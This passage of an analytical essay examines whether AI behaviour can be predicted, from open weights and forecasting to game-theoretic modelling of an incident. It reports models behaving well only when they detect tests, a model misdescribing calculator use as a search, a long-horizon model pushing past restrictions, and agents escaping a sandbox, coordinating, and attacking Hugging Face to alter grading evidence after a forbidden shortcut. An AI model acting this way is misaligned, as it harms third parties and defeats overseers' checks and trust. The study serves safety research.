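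Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can enter a conversation and calculate the exact probability of each possible next word. Full replies are too numerous to list, since a 20-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. But a person who wants to know whether the model would accept an offer can make the offer to a private copy 1,000 times and count the acceptances. The measured rate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true probability. A long negotiation is harder to predict, because each new message creates another situation to test.

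The weights also don't show whether a company has added hidden instructions, connected other software or filtered the replies, and customers may not know which version they are using. Even if they had the weights and knew all of this, they wouldn't know the random draws, which decided the outcome of the six-move centipede game.

An inspection can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers August 2025 to March 2026, when the company moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In later tests on coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so even someone who had studied the older model carefully would have been wrong about the newer one.

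When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified almost all standard test tasks as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it detects a test. In game theory, this is still one fixed strategy, because a strategy can depend on what the player observes, including signs of a test. An inspector who observes the model only in tests therefore sees only part of its strategy.

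More access to rivals' prices doesn't always intensify competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol sellers who shared detailed, frequently updated prices until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Margins then rose. A seller that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't respond to them quickly, so its own price becomes a commitment that the others can see and rely on. In Germany, by contrast, margins rose when stations responded faster. Game theory allows both results, so making machines' behaviour more visible won't necessarily help their customers.

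### Forecasts that worked and failures nobody foresaw

Developers have copies of their models and records of real conversations, so they can often forecast behaviour well. In OpenAI's method, a new model writes its own replies to recent conversations that an older model had with users. Researchers then count how often the new model does something unwanted.

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Across all the models in the study, including older ones for which OpenAI made its predictions retrospectively, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction might have been 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in ChatGPT during the period, in which a model used its web browser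 as a calculator and presented this as a search.

These are forecasts of averages over many conversations, so they don't conflict with proofs that nobody can predict every program or every move. The models also had no access to the forecasts, so they could not respond to them by behaving differently.

Rare behaviour is harder to forecast, and OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million messages would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million about nine times in ten, but that failure would happen about 100 times in a billion messages. Outsiders are also at a disadvantage, because the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations to 2.44 with public ones.

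OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behavior that the company's existing tests had missed. During limited internal use, a model built to work on its own for long periods kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single steps. When it replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

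Undecidability seems to have had little to do with this failure. The tests resembled short tasks, but the model was doing long ones. OpenAI could find the problem by watching the model in use. This takes less effort than a proof, but it works only after the behaviour has begun.

### A mean field model of one incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their isolated environment, coordinated on an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, came with a timeline for each agent on the board. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, used the timelines to test a game-theoretic model of the attack.

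A mean field game has a very large number of small, interchangeable players. Each responds to what the crowd as a whole is doing, and no single opponent matters. In Graber's model, the agents already have answers to their test tasks but got them by a forbidden shortcut. Each thinks there is some probability b that the grader will check how it got the answer. If the grader doesn't check, the answer passes anyway, and attacking only adds a risk of being caught. If the grader does check, the answer fails unless someone alters the evidence. Let r measure how easily an attack could alter it and h the risk that an attacker expects to run. Attacking is worthwhile only if

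b × r > (1 − b) × h, or equivalently b > h/(h + r).

With h = 0.5 and r = 1, agents attack if they think a check is more than 33 percent likely. With r = 0.1, the threshold rises to 83 percent. If nobody can alter the evidence, r is zero and only an agent certain of a check could have a reason to attack. Graber proves that if the agents' shared belief is below the threshold, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody attacks.

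Graber then compared the model with six features of the real episode, including the share of agents that attacked (684 of 1,206), a long period in which about 22 percent of those present were attacking, and a sudden surge. The error in this table is the typical gap between the model and the record in the share of agents that had attacked so far:

| Model | Features matched | Error, in percentage points |
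|---|---|---|
| Simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it | – | 4.3 |
| Basic game | 2 | 5.4 |
| Game given the times of the agents' main discoveries | 4 | 6.5 |
| The same, with beliefs that differ between agents | 5 | 2.0 |
| The same, but agents don't affect each other or know when discoveries will come | 5 | About 2 |

The basic game got the total and the time of the surge about right, but none of the 3,454 solutions produced the long period before the surge. It also had 309 agents starting to attack in the busiest hour, compared with the actual 100. No version matched all six features, and the best ones left too many agents not attacking near the end.

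The later versions of the model do well partly because Graber gave them the times of six discoveries that made attacking easier. A few coordinating agents and those they assigned made these discoveries, and a model of interchangeable players can't generate them. In the last version, the modelled agents don't influence each other. They hold different beliefs and react to the same news, so, as Graber admits, this version "is not, at its best point, a game".

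The threshold theorem is still correct for agents that meet its assumptions, but these agents did not, because they were neither interchangeable nor alike in their beliefs. They were also wrong about the grader. The published version of the test included a check that was missing from the version OpenAI was running, so the attack gained them nothing. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, these agents got no feedback that could correct their belief, and they held it to the end.

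### Missing comparisons and missing reports

Nobody can rerun that week in July with evidence the agents couldn't alter, or without the few agents that made the discoveries. Graber's recommendation to protect the evidence is sensible, but the record contains no case of anyone trying it. The petrol study is stronger here because it includes thousands of stations that didn't adopt, although it still relies on an assumption about why the others did.

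The reports are also selective. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI, and even the independent reviewers depended on the company for transcripts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out what the company still hadn't disclosed when the reports on the incident came out. Companies also can't report episodes they haven't noticed, and according to Graber, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only about a week after activity on the message board had died down. Nobody can estimate how common such episodes are from the ones that became public.

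None of these cases tests Ismail's theorem directly, because nobody has shown that any system is superhuman in every game. No number of successes could show this, because there would always be games the system hadn't played. A pricing program plays one game, and two stations that both raise their prices can both earn more without either outperforming the other.
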